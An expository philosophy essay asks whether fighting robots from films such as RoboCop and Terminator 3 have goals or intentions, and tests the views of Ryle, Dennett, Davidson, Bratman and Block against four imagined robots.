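# Can a fighting robot have goals or intentions? Ignored surrenders, hesitation and the tests for agency

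## Two scenes from fiction and the terms of the question

Whether a machine can have goals or intentions is a question in the philosophy of action and the philosophy of mind. The answer depends on what must be true of a thing for statements such as "it wanted this" or "it meant to do that" to be correct, rather than just convenient ways of speaking. People often talk about machines this way, and it usually matters little whether they are correct, but films about fighting robots include cases where it matters a good deal.

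In Paul Verhoeven's *RoboCop* (1987), an executive named Dick Jones shows his company's board ED-209, the prototype of a police robot the company wants to sell, and picks a junior colleague, Kinney, to play the suspect. According to the plot summary in Filmsite's *RoboCop (1987)*, Kinney points a pistol at the robot, which orders him to put it down and gives him 20 seconds to comply. He throws the pistol on the floor. The robot steps forward, growls, announces that he now has 15 seconds, counts down and shoots him dead, citing a section of the penal code on physical force. Jones assures the chairman that this is "only a glitch".

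Published accounts of the scene explain ED-209's response to the surrender in different ways. In MovieMaker's *ED-209 in RoboCop (1987)*, the robot "doesn't see" Kinney drop the gun, while Filmsite writes that it malfunctioned, which is also Jones's explanation. Neither uses the natural description, that ED-209 ignored the surrender. These three descriptions compete. To ignore the dropped gun, ED-209 must have registered it and carried on, which is impossible if it never saw the gun drop. A malfunction, like that of a lift, requires no mind at all.

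In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), an enemy machine reprograms the Terminator, a humanoid robot, to kill John Connor. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Terminator 3*, the Terminator had earlier been programmed to assassinate Connor and then to protect him. It is about to kill him, as he urges it to choose between its conflicting programs, when it forces its own system to shut down and Connor escapes. Terminator Wiki's *Terminator 3* gives a motive: "To avoid killing Connor, he shuts himself down." A less charitable description would be that conflicting commands crashed the system.

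Roy Batty in *Blade Runner* (1982) also spares a man. When Deckard, who has been hunting him, loses his grip on a rooftop, Batty catches him and hauls him to safety. Batty is an easier case than the Terminator because he is a replicant, an artificial person of flesh and blood who talks about his memories and his coming death, and the film gives its audience strong reason to think that he has a mind.

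### A wink and a twitch

Verbs such as "ignore" and "hesitate" describe more than physical movement. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle explained this with an example that the anthropologist Geertz (1973) retells in *The Interpretation of Cultures*. Two boys each rapidly close the right eye, one because of an involuntary twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record the same movement in both cases, but only the winker is communicating. He is deliberately passing a particular message to a particular person, in a code they both know, without the rest of the company noticing. Ryle then adds a third boy, who makes the same movement to parody the wink and amuse his friends, and who may first practise it at home in front of a mirror.

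Ryle called the report of the bare movement a "thin description" and the report of what the boy is up to a "thick" one. When the boy winks, closing his eye and winking are a single action. The philosopher Descombes (2002) explains in *A confusion of tongues* that the layers are all in the description, and that Ryle drew a point of grammar from this. Some verbs, such as "obey", can never give the thin description. Ryle called these verbs adverbial. An officer cannot just order a soldier to obey; he has to name something for the soldier to do, such as lowering his arms. The soldier then obeys by lowering his arms and has nothing further to do, although people also lower their arms without obeying anybody.

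"Ignore" and "hesitate" fit the same pattern. A man who ignores a knock at the door goes on reading, as does a man who never heard it. A diver who hesitates at the end of the board stands just as still as one who is waiting for the whistle. So the footage of ED-209 carrying on with its countdown, or of the Terminator stopping short of the kill, is enough to establish the thin description but not the thick one.

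Ryle thought it a mistake to explain the difference between a wink and a twitch by a hidden event inside the winker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* sets out his reasons. People constantly apply mental verbs to one another, usually get them right, and correct them when they turn out wrong. If the verbs named hidden events, only the person concerned could check them, and it would be a mystery how the rest of us use them so well. The entry extends the argument to computations and events in the brain, which most of us cannot observe either.

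Ryle allowed that two creatures could behave identically, in the narrow sense of making the same bodily movements, and still differ in ways that matter. He looked for the difference in the surrounding circumstances and in what else each creature could be relied on to do. In his example, saying that John knows French entitles us to expect an open-ended range of things, such as that he follows what he reads in *Le Monde* and manages on the telephone. Many of Ryle's successors, including Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, thought he had misconstrued the link between mind and behaviour, and they returned to explaining behaviour by inner causes.

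This old dispute is unusual in the case of robots, because an engineer can open one up and read the whole program. But somebody still has to decide which programs count as ignoring a surrender, and reading the code will not answer that question.

### Goals, intentions and reasons

Several words in this area overlap or merely sound alike, and arguments about machines go wrong when one slides into another.

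A *goal* is an outcome towards which behaviour is directed. A dog that digs for a buried bone has the bone as its goal, and if a root blocks the way, the dog digs round it. One dispute is over what makes behaviour count as directed at an outcome. A *derived goal* is one that a thing has only because someone built it, programmed it or uses it for that purpose. A corkscrew, for example, has the derived goal of opening bottles because people make and use it for that.

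An *intention* is a commitment to do something, or the purpose with which someone does it. A woman who decides on Monday to visit her brother on Saturday has that intention all week, even while she is asleep. When she walks to the station on Saturday, she does so with the intention of catching a train.

*Intentionality* is a philosopher's term for the property of being about something, and it is broader than intention. Every intention has intentionality, since an intention to visit a brother is about the brother. The belief that it is raining and the fear of rain also have it, because both are about the weather, though neither is a plan to do anything.

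*Agency* is the capacity to act, rather than just be moved or triggered. A swimmer exercises it by diving into the pool, but not by being pushed in. Definitions vary widely in how much they require. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, mention a proposal by the biologist Michael Levin on which even a memory can count as an agent, because it sustains itself against attempts to suppress it. They also cite a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that counts a thermostat. They themselves require much more. An agent must build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the best expected result. They do not claim that this is the only proper concept of agency, and adopting it as the definition would rule out every machine that does not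 plan, without any argument for doing so.

*Acting for a reason* means doing something because of a consideration that counts in its favour. A driver brakes because a child has run into the road. At the same moment, another driver's foot slips onto the brake. Both cars stop, as the situation required, but only the first driver stopped because of the child.

A machine can have some of these properties without the others. A speed camera stores a picture of one particular car, which is a kind of aboutness, though many would say it is borrowed from the people who look at the picture. The camera is not committed to doing anything. A homing torpedo corrects its course whenever its target turns, so it arguably has a goal, but it does not plan ahead and cannot consider whether the ship is worth sinking. One could therefore say that the torpedo has a goal but neither intentions nor reasons. The same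 may be true of ED-209, so "does it have a mind?" is too broad a question to start with.

### Four robots with the same movements

Four imaginary robots have identical bodies but work differently. In the shooting scene, each one warns a man, keeps counting down after he drops his gun, and fires at zero. In the stopping scene, each raises its arm over a man on the ground, holds it still for two seconds, and lowers it. Footage of all four robots would look the same.

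The **scripted robot** plays a fixed sequence, as a musical box does. Its program is a list of times and movements: first warning at 0 seconds, second warning at 5, fire at 20. It may have no camera, and nothing in the room, including the gun on the floor, changes what it does. For the stopping scene, its programmer wrote a two-second pause into the list. The film used something similar. For its walking shots, ED-209 was a miniature about 30 centimetres tall that animators moved one frame at a time, yet Filmsite describes the robot as having a "childish temper tantrum" when it lies on its back after falling on the stairs.

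The **rule-following robot** applies fixed if-then rules to its sensor readings. Russell and Norvig call this type a simple reflex agent, and Adlam and colleagues give as examples the thermostat and the robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it meets an obstacle. In the shooting, one rule makes the robot fire if a person is in the target zone and the countdown reads zero. No rule covers a gun on the floor. Two other rules produce the stop. One halts the arm if the figure below lies still, and the other lowers the arm if it has been still for two seconds. Unlike the scripted robot, this one responds to its surroundings, so it would not have fired if Kinney had left the target zone in time.

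The **habit-trained robot** has learned by reward what to do in each situation. Its trainers staged thousands of mock arrests and scored its actions with a number, the reward. For every pairing of a situation with an action, the robot stores a value, a running estimate of how well that action pays there. In the simplest version, each reward moves the estimate part of the way towards itself:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

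Here α is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. With α at 0.1, a reward of 1 raises a value of 0.5 to 0.55. The robot then performs the action with the highest stored value in the current situation. In its training the suspects always kept their guns, so firing at zero kept bringing rewards, and the robot groups the man who dropped his gun with those suspects. When it stood over a fallen man, its trainers rewarded it for freezing and then for lowering the arm after two seconds. The stored value of firing summarizes the rewards that firing has brought, and nothing in the robot represents the effects of firing, such as a dead man on the floor.

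The **planning robot** does represent that. It predicts what each option would bring about and chooses by the value of the result. Adlam and colleagues give the standard formula for the expected utility of an action *i*:

$$E_i = \sum_j p^i_j \, U^i_j$$

For each action, the robot multiplies the probability of each possible outcome *j* by the value of that outcome, and adds up the products. Suppose its designers set the value of an ended threat at +5 and that of a renewed threat at −5, and gave the man's life no value at all. Firing is certain to end the threat, so it scores 5. If holding fire leaves a 0.1 chance that he picks the gun up again, it scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4. The robot therefore fires, even though the calculation took account of the dropped gun, which is why the chance is as low as 0.1. In the stopping scene, the robot's camera gets a clear view of the man's face only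 when the arm is already up. The program takes two seconds to recalculate the options, this time with a high value on this particular man's survival, and the robot lowers its arm.

The four behave alike in these two scenes but would differ elsewhere. A programmer could try to extend the match with a table that lists the right action for every possible input, but Adlam and colleagues point out that in any complex setting such a table would need too many entries to be workable. Sooner or later the planning robot would cope with a situation that the scripted robot's programmer had not foreseen. That leaves open whether this difference matters to what happened in the boardroom, where all four did the same thing, and whether the difference that counts lies in the machinery, in its history, or in something that all four lack.

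Philosophers have given four kinds of answer to the question of what, if anything, makes the mental verbs true of each robot. The first is that goals are patterns in behaviour, so a robot has a goal if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires, which Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. The second is that an intention is a state inside the robot that represents what is to be done and causes the robot to do it. The third is that what a robot's goals are, and whether they are its own, depends on the design, training or selection that produced them. The fourth, and most demanding, is that a robot intends nothing unless it understands what it is doing, is conscious, or has something of its own to lose.

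## The view that goals are patterns in what a machine does

Philosophers call the view that goals are patterns in behaviour *interpretationism*. Its best-known defender, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, starts from the fact that people routinely predict one another, mostly with success, by working out what the other person believes and wants. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that having beliefs and desires just means being predictable in this way, reliably and over a wide range of behaviour. He calls anything that qualifies an *intentional system*. If he is right, whether ED-209 has a goal depends on how well that goal predicts what the robot does, and nobody has to find the goal in its circuits.

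### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Someone playing chess against a computer wants to know its next move. Dennett distinguishes three strategies for finding out, which he calls stances.

The *physical stance* relies on the laws of physics. The player would have to work out the state of every circuit and calculate what the current will do next. This would work in principle, but the calculation would take far longer than the game. The method works well in simpler cases, such as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot on a hot burner.

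Someone taking the *design stance* ignores the physics and assumes that the machine will do what its designers built it to do. People predict what alarm clocks will do this way without knowing whether they contain springs or chips. The chess player could read the computer's program and carry out its steps by hand, which is far less work than calculating the physics but still hopeless if the program compares many thousands of positions. The design stance also fails when the machine malfunctions. As Dennett points out, predicting what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do requires going back to the physics.

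The *intentional stance* has four steps. First, the player decides to treat the computer as a rational agent. Second, she works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. Here, those beliefs concern the position of the pieces and the rules of the game. Third, she works out what it ought to want, which is to win and therefore to keep its pieces. Fourth, she predicts what an agent with those beliefs and desires would do. In Dennett's example, she predicts that the computer will not take her knight, because it knows that it would then lose a rook and does not want to. These predictions are seldom exact, but perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering, and the player can ignore the rest.

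The same steps predict what ED-209 should do. A police robot ought to want armed suspects disarmed and ought to believe what is plainly in front of it, so it should hold its fire once the pistol is on the floor. It fires, so the interpretation has to change. Saying that ED-209 did not see the gun drop corrects its beliefs. Saying that it ignored the surrender corrects its desires, since it must have wanted something that the surrender did not give it. Saying that it malfunctioned abandons the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Only more facts about how the robot behaves could show which correction is best.

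### When a pattern is real

The intentional stance might be only a shortcut for people who cannot do the physics, however well it predicts. Dennett takes a version of this objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. They would not need to credit us with beliefs. Dennett replies that they would miss something real. When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict each movement of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords. But unless they also see that he is placing an order, they do not know that countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market.

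In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds it. He considers pictures of 900 dots, each black or white. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits and works for any picture, even pure noise. If the dots form five black bars, the sender can instead give a short rule, "ten black, ten white, and so on", and list the dots that break it. A position among 900 takes 10 bits to state, so nine misplaced dots add only 90 bits. The pattern can be rough, and a simple rule with many exceptions may be more useful than an accurate one that takes too long to use, depending on how serious the errors are.

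He then uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway, to move from dots to goals. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell is off. This rule determines everything that happens in the grid, and nothing is hidden. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer that plays chess. One estimate, which includes the ability to copy itself, is 10<sup>13</sup> cells, which would need a screen three kilometres wide at a millimetre per cell. Anyone with enough time could predict the computer's next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who recognises that the cells are playing chess can instead look for White's best move, and will usually get the same answer.

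This is the strongest argument for interpretationism. The cells have no hidden inner life, but describing them as "trying to achieve checkmate" still captures something objective, because it yields predictions that nobody could otherwise make with so little computation. On Dennett's view, a goal is real when attributing it to a system makes such predictions possible. He adds that these patterns have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a crowd, and we learn more about the size of the crowd from what passers-by take the sign to mean than from the colour of its lettering.

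People also see patterns that are not there. Tyler Millhouse, a researcher on complex systems, says in the Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns* that human pattern-finders are "on a hair-trigger", and psychologists have run many experiments on how readily people attribute minds. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how real Dennett takes his patterns to be, and proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short program can interpret the system that way. Someone ingenious enough could match the ripples on a pond to the moves of a chess game, but the matching rule would be about as long as the game itself, so the pond would fail the test. Other researchers have proposed numerical measures of goal-directedness.

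### Purpose and guilt

If a chess computer can want to protect its rook, perhaps a robot can want to kill someone and might then be a murderer. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020), an essay first published in the 1990s, discusses HAL 9000, the spaceship computer that kills four of the crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, and Dennett points out that the legal test is for states such as purpose and belief, not for feelings such as remorse. He thinks that many existing computer programs have purposes and beliefs. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match, the computer found the winning moves, not its designers, so Dennett gives it the credit.

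Deep Blue can get credit for a win, but it has no opportunity to become guilty of wrongdoing, because it can only play chess and cannot even cheat. Dennett also holds that moral responsibility requires a *higher-order intentional system*, one with beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Such a system could notice and criticise its own bad habits of thought. Deep Blue avoids searching the same line of play twice, but its designers fixed that policy and it cannot examine it. HAL, by contrast, seems to have thoughts about his own thoughts. He remarks that he has never seen anything quite like a certain fault, and he complains that he cannot rid himself of his suspicions about the mission.

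Even so, HAL might have an excuse. Dennett considers insanity, brainwashing and duress, the last because the crew were planning to disconnect him. The test for brainwashing is whether the agent can still think for itself, meaning that new evidence and arguments can still change what it does. ED-209 could therefore have shot Kinney on purpose without being guilty, because it gives no sign of having views about its own aims. The Terminator is harder to judge. Reprogramming resembles brainwashing, and when Connor urges the Terminator to choose, he is in effect testing whether reasons can still change what it does.

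### From chess computers to language agents

In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply interpretationism to *language agents*, programs that combine a large language model with a written record of the agent's observations, desires and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent in the town starts with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. The program adds the agent's observations to a running memory, selects the important ones and has the language model plan the agent's day. The plan can change as things happen. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its arrangements.

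Knowing about the party lets an observer see what the seemingly unrelated conversations have in common and predict the next one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on any viable version of interpretationism. They say the same of *dispositionalism*, except for versions that also require conscious experience. Dispositionalism is the closely related view that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On both views, a goal still counts if a programmer wrote it into the agent's description, because its origin does not matter. The argument depends on accepting one of these theories, so it will not persuade anyone who rejects both.

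*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) argues that a low-level description of a system does not make a higher-level one false. This is a reply to skeptics who say that a machine is really just running an algorithm and that talk of its beliefs and desires is a useful fiction. A neuroscientist can describe a voter as a network of firing neurons, but we need her preferences to explain why she chose one party over another. List thinks that we may likewise need beliefs and desires to explain what an AI system does, even though it runs an algorithm.

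List also gives predictive success a different role. For Dennett, having goals just means being predictable from the intentional stance. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the interpreter. He treats the stance's success as evidence of a capacity that the system really has, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. That evidence can mislead, so an engineer could open up a machine that passed for an agent and discover that it was not one. Dennett's definition rules this out, because any machine that is predictable in this way has goals.

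The evidence is stronger for some systems than for others. List mentions the complaint that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts. If this happens often enough, no single set of beliefs will predict its next answer. List agrees with the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that whether AI systems have stable beliefs is largely an empirical question.

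### Does everything have goals?

If something has goals whenever attributing them predicts its behaviour, goals may turn up everywhere. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern were rational, believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there, it would not move, and it does not. Dennett excludes it because taking the intentional stance towards it gives us no new predictive power. Everyone already knew that it would stay put, and he had picked beliefs and desires to fit.

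A thermostat is harder to exclude, because it responds to the room. We can say that it turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough, and Dennett accepts this in a very reduced sense. The thermostat has no concept of heat or a boiler. If somebody connected it to other equipment, it could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the most we can say is that it believes something is too high or too low.

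Dennett then imagines engineers improving the thermostat. They give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that the occupants can complain to it, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the same machinery could do fewer other jobs, and its internal states become more specifically about heat and about this room. Dennett denies that there is a "magic moment" at which it starts to represent the world. He thinks the difference between a thermostat and a person is enormous, but still a difference of degree.

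Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that interpretationists like Dennett require the intentional stance to explain a thing better than its physics or design does, a test that a thermometer would fail. List uses a similar standard to deny free will to both thermostats and chess computers. He says a rule that takes each board position to the next could describe a chess computer without mentioning choice. But he concedes in a note that the rule might have to refer to the function the program uses to rank its moves, in which case it would not really avoid the talk of choosing the best move. That concession favours Dennett on chess computers. List has the better case on thermostats, even by Dennett's own standard of economy, because a sentence about a switch and a temperature covers everything a thermostat will ever do, and saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees is no shorter.

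### To kill, to win or to obey

Two people can agree that ED-209 had a goal and disagree about what it was. It might have wanted to kill Kinney, to win the confrontation by leaving him unable to resist, or to obey its orders. All three goals predict that it would shoot him, but they predict different behavior in other situations. A robot that wanted to kill would fire on an unconscious man, one that wanted only to win would have no reason to, and one that wanted to obey would stop when someone countermanded the order.

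So the first reply is to look at more behaviour. Dennett borrows an analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who compared interpretation to codebreaking. Several solutions may fit a short coded message, but the longer the message, the less likely it is that two unrelated solutions will both fit. ED-209's demonstration is like a very short message, so several interpretations of its behaviour may fit.

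Dennett thinks that observing more behaviour will not always settle which interpretation of it is right. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who have different theories of what a woman, Ella, believes and wants. Over the years both theories predict her behaviour equally well, though they fail on different occasions. Brown then predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, Jones disagrees, and she does it. Dennett denies that this proves Brown right, because Jones can count it as one of the errors he always allowed for, as Brown did when Ella ordered steak instead of lobster. There could be two real patterns in her behaviour and no deeper fact to decide between them. Some interpretations are simply wrong, though, and this shows when defending them takes ever more far-fetched stories, such as that someone mistook the bullets in a gun for chocolates wrapped in foil.

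This is hard to accept about a killing, where people want to know what the killer meant to do. McCarthy thought the demand for precision was a mistake. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written before Dennett's paper was in print, he says that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that insisting on a definition for every possible case destroys them without justification. Engineers can look inside a robot, however, and in the planning robot they would find the value +5 beside "threat ended" and no value for the man's life, which suggests that it wanted to win. An interpretationist can use those numbers to predict what the robot would do in other situations, but cannot say that the numbers themselves make that answer correct.

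### The four robots in the two scenes

The shortest description of the **scripted robot** is its script, which is enough to predict everything it does in the shooting scene. Crediting it with a wish to stop an armed man would lead to wrong predictions, since it would fire the same way in an empty room. It therefore had no goal, and it neither meant to kill the man nor ignored his surrender. In the stopping scene, describing its pause as hesitation would not help predict anything that can't already be predicted from the script.

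Like the thermostat, the **rule-following robot** has at most the goal its behaviour shows, which is to fire at whoever is in the target zone when the countdown ends. Nothing it does depends on where the gun is, so it has no belief about the gun on the floor and cannot have ignored the surrender. In the stopping scene, its rules would make it stop its arm over a shop dummy too, which we wouldn't expect if it stopped out of mercy or doubt.

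The intentional stance starts to be a useful shortcut with the **habit-trained robot**. A full list of its stored values would be enormous, while "it wants to stop people with guns" is short and fits most of what it learned to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that some dispositional theories would credit even a simple learner of this kind with beliefs. The shooting is one of the cases that don't fit the pattern. An interpreter can say that the robot wrongly believed the man was still armed, or that the shot was simply an error, and there may be no fact about which is right. Either way, the robot did not ignore a surrender it had recognised. In the stopping scene, we can say that it aims to spare the man, because it has reliably spared other fallen men. But its pause is part of the same routine and is not a sign of indecision.

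The **planning robot** is the clearest case of a machine with goals. Someone who knows that it wants the threat to end and cares nothing for the man's life can predict what it will do in situations its designers never thought of. It would shoot anyone who had even the slightest chance of becoming a threat again, because holding fire would then always score less than firing. So it shot the man to end the threat, knowing his gun was on the floor. Of the four, it comes closest to having ignored his surrender. In the stopping scene, it would have struck if it had seen a stranger's face, so "hesitated" reasonably describes the two seconds it spent recalculating. On Dennett's account, it would still not be guilty of the shooting, because it has no beliefs about its own beliefs.

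All of this depends on what the robots would do in other situations, not on how they work inside. If a scripted machine, like the one the philosopher Ned Block imagined, had a stored response for every possible situation and always did what the planning robot would do, a strict interpretationist would have to credit it with the same goals.

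## The view that intentions are inner states that cause the action

On the second view of goals and intentions, an intention is a state inside the agent that represents some action or result and causes the agent to bring it about. A robot with no such state therefore has no intentions, however well it performs. This view explains why few people would say that a machine that looks up every response has the same goals as the planning robot, even if the two always did the same things.

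### Reasons as causes

In the 1950s many philosophers denied that reasons could cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that Gilbert's decision to propose to Gertrude could not cause him to kneel, even when someone cites it to explain why he knelt. The American philosopher Donald Davidson did most to change their minds, with a 1963 essay that opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001).

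On Davidson's account, a person who acts for a reason has a *pro attitude* towards actions of a certain kind and believes that the action is of that kind. A pro attitude, in Davidson's sense, is any way of being in favour of something, from a lifelong principle to a passing whim. For example, a man pulling up weeds wants a beautiful lawn and believes that weeding will help him get one. Together, the attitude and the belief show what he saw in favour of weeding.

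Davidson also claimed, controversially, that they cause the weeding. Someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a driver nearing a turn knows he ought to signal, and raises his arm out of the window. He may be signalling, or he may have just seen a friend and be waving. Either way, he has the same reason to signal and his arm makes the same movement. Davidson's opponents said that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern, such as the rules of the road. Davidson agreed, but those rules are there even if the driver is waving. If we say that he raised his arm *because* he wanted to signal, we need an account of that "because", and Davidson thought the ordinary notion of a cause was the only good one available.

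He also pointed out that one action can have many descriptions, and that a reason may apply to only some of them. A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These all describe a single action, but he turned on the light intentionally and alerted the prowler unintentionally. Likewise, if no state inside ED-209 represented the surrender, it could have shot the suspect intentionally without intentionally shooting a man who had surrendered.

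### The right cause by the wrong route

A belief and a desire can cause the action they give someone a reason to do without making it intentional. Davidson imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This thought so unnerves him that his grip slips. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he never chose to let go. Philosophers call this kind of link between reason and movement a *deviant causal chain*.

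Some causal chains go wrong outside the body. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. David Armstrong proposed that the chain of events must roughly match the agent's own reasoning about how his action would work. That condition may rule out the pigs case, but in the climber's case the chain goes wrong earlier, between his thoughts and the movement of his hand. Davidson considered adding that the belief and the desire must first cause a further desire to let go, but saw that the same problem could arise between that desire and the movement. He despaired of spelling out how the belief and the desire must cause the movement for it to be intentional.

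A robot can go wrong as the climber did. Suppose it stands over a man with its arm raised, under one command to kill him and another to protect him. Each command sends current to the same motor, the overload trips a switch, and the arm locks. The command to protect the man helped cause the stop it required, but the robot did not spare him intentionally. In a second robot, a program compares the two commands, gives priority to protecting the man and stops the motor. The two stops would look the same on film, as a deliberate shutdown and a crash would in *Terminator 3*.

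Many philosophers have since replied that an intention must guide a movement as well as start it. If the man rolled towards the raised arm, the second robot would move its arm out of his way, while the jammed arm would stay where it was. Nobody has turned this idea into a definition that all sides accept, but an engineer could tell the two machines apart without one.

### Intentions as commitments

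Davidson's 1963 essay was about the purpose with which someone acts. But a man may intend to build a squirrel house and never start, so there is no action for the intention to explain. Davidson had assumed that this kind of intending would be easy to understand once he had dealt with action. Fifteen years later he admitted that he had been wrong, and that it now seemed to him the basic kind.

The American philosopher Michael Bratman gave the best-known account of this view in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). A woman can, without being irrational, want both to visit her brother on Saturday and to spend the day in the garden. Once she intends to visit him, she stops weighing the two and doesn't start again unless something new comes up. The intention also leads her to work out how to get there, so she looks up the trains, and to turn down invitations for Saturday that she would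 otherwise have considered. Bratman thought that people need such commitments because they have little time to think and have to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves.

The same three roles help to separate what someone intends from what he merely expects. Bratman compares two bomber pilots. One drops his bombs to kill children and so terrorise the enemy population. The other attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the children to die, but only the first pilot intends their deaths. If each then considered a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, the first pilot would have to reject it because it would defeat his plan. The second pilot's plan would give him no reason to reject it.

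### Software with a list of intentions

Bratman worked with computer scientists on programs designed along these lines, and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed them into *belief-desire-intention* software. Such a program stores three kinds of data. Its "beliefs" record the state of the world, for example that a man is in the doorway. Its "desires" are the results it might pursue. Its "intentions" are the plans it has adopted. The program repeatedly reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, finds plans in its library that suit them, adopts one, and carries out the next step. It drops a plan that has succeeded or become impossible, and it rejects new plans that conflict with those it has adopted.

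The programmer also decides how often the program reconsiders its plans. David Kinny and Georgeff tested this in 1991 with simulated agents on a grid. Bold agents, which finished each plan before thinking again, did well when their world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast. If ED-209 ran such a program, an over-bold setting would explain the shooting. It would have adopted the plan to fire at the end of its countdown while the suspect was still armed, and would not have reconsidered it when the gun hit the floor.

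None of this shows that the program has intentions, because a programmer can give a variable any name. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked the use of such suggestive names. He proposed that a researcher who has called the main part of his program UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether anybody still believes that it understands. The list of intentions would pass part of this test, because under the name G0034 it would still end the program's deliberation, start its search for means and exclude conflicting plans, which is what Bratman said intentions do. A *functionalist*, who identifies mental states by their causes and effects, would count that in favour of calling the list's contents intentions. Block's example of a state identified this way is pain, which tends to come from bodily damage and to produce a desire to be rid of it.

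But an intention also has to be about something, and the software meets this condition less well. If an entry called "surrender" does nothing except switch off one plan when one sensor reading changes, it could just as well stand for an open valve. Davidson gave a similar warning in a 1973 essay, in which he imagined Art, an artificial man whom nobody could tell from a human being, inside or out, and whose makers could explain his every movement by physics. Davidson denied that building Art with information-processing circuits would settle whether the information was information for Art or only for his makers. To find out what Art believed, they would have to interpret what he did, as they would with a person. A small belief-desire-intention program therefore has states that work like commitments, but it is doubtful that they are commitments to spare a man or to shoot him. This becomes less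 doubtful as each entry plays a part in more of what the program does.

Davidson did think that looking inside Art could give us reason to deny that he has a mind. If Art's makers found a radio receiver in him and learned that someone else was sending the signals that moved him, nobody would still be tempted to think he had one.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block made the general case for considering a system's internal workings, as well as its behavior, when judging whether it is intelligent. He opposed the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He started with Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool, as Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist showed in the 1960s. The program, which Block puts at about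 200 lines of code, picked out words such as "father" and returned a stock question about them. Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore gave his opponents a better test than Turing's. He let them assume a perfect definition of a sensible reply and required the machine to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.

Block then described a machine that would pass the test. Its programmers write out every possible conversation of, say, an hour in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a first remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. It can discuss anything for an hour, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the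 programmers had done all the thinking. If he is right, behaving sensibly is not enough for thought, and how the machine produces its answers matters too.

On Block's view, a thinking machine doesn't have to work as people do. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology is quite unlike ours, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out some kinds of inner workings but doesn't require any particular kind.

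The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. Even a crude robot camera with 100 rows of 100 dots, each black or white, can produce 2<sup>10,000</sup> different pictures, or about 10<sup>3,010</sup>. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so a table with one row for each picture could not exist, let alone one with a row for each sequence of pictures. Block accepted this but said the machine only had to be possible in principle, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. If the claim is that thinking is just behaving sensibly, a machine that behaves sensibly without thinking is a counterexample even if nobody could build it.

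The reply does show that any real system that copes with a wide range of situations must be doing something other than looking up answers, so behaviour over a long enough trial is good evidence of what is going on inside. A short trial is weaker evidence, because a lookup table that could pass it is easy to make. ED-209's demonstration lasted less than a minute, with a suspect who obeyed, and a dozen stored responses would have covered it.

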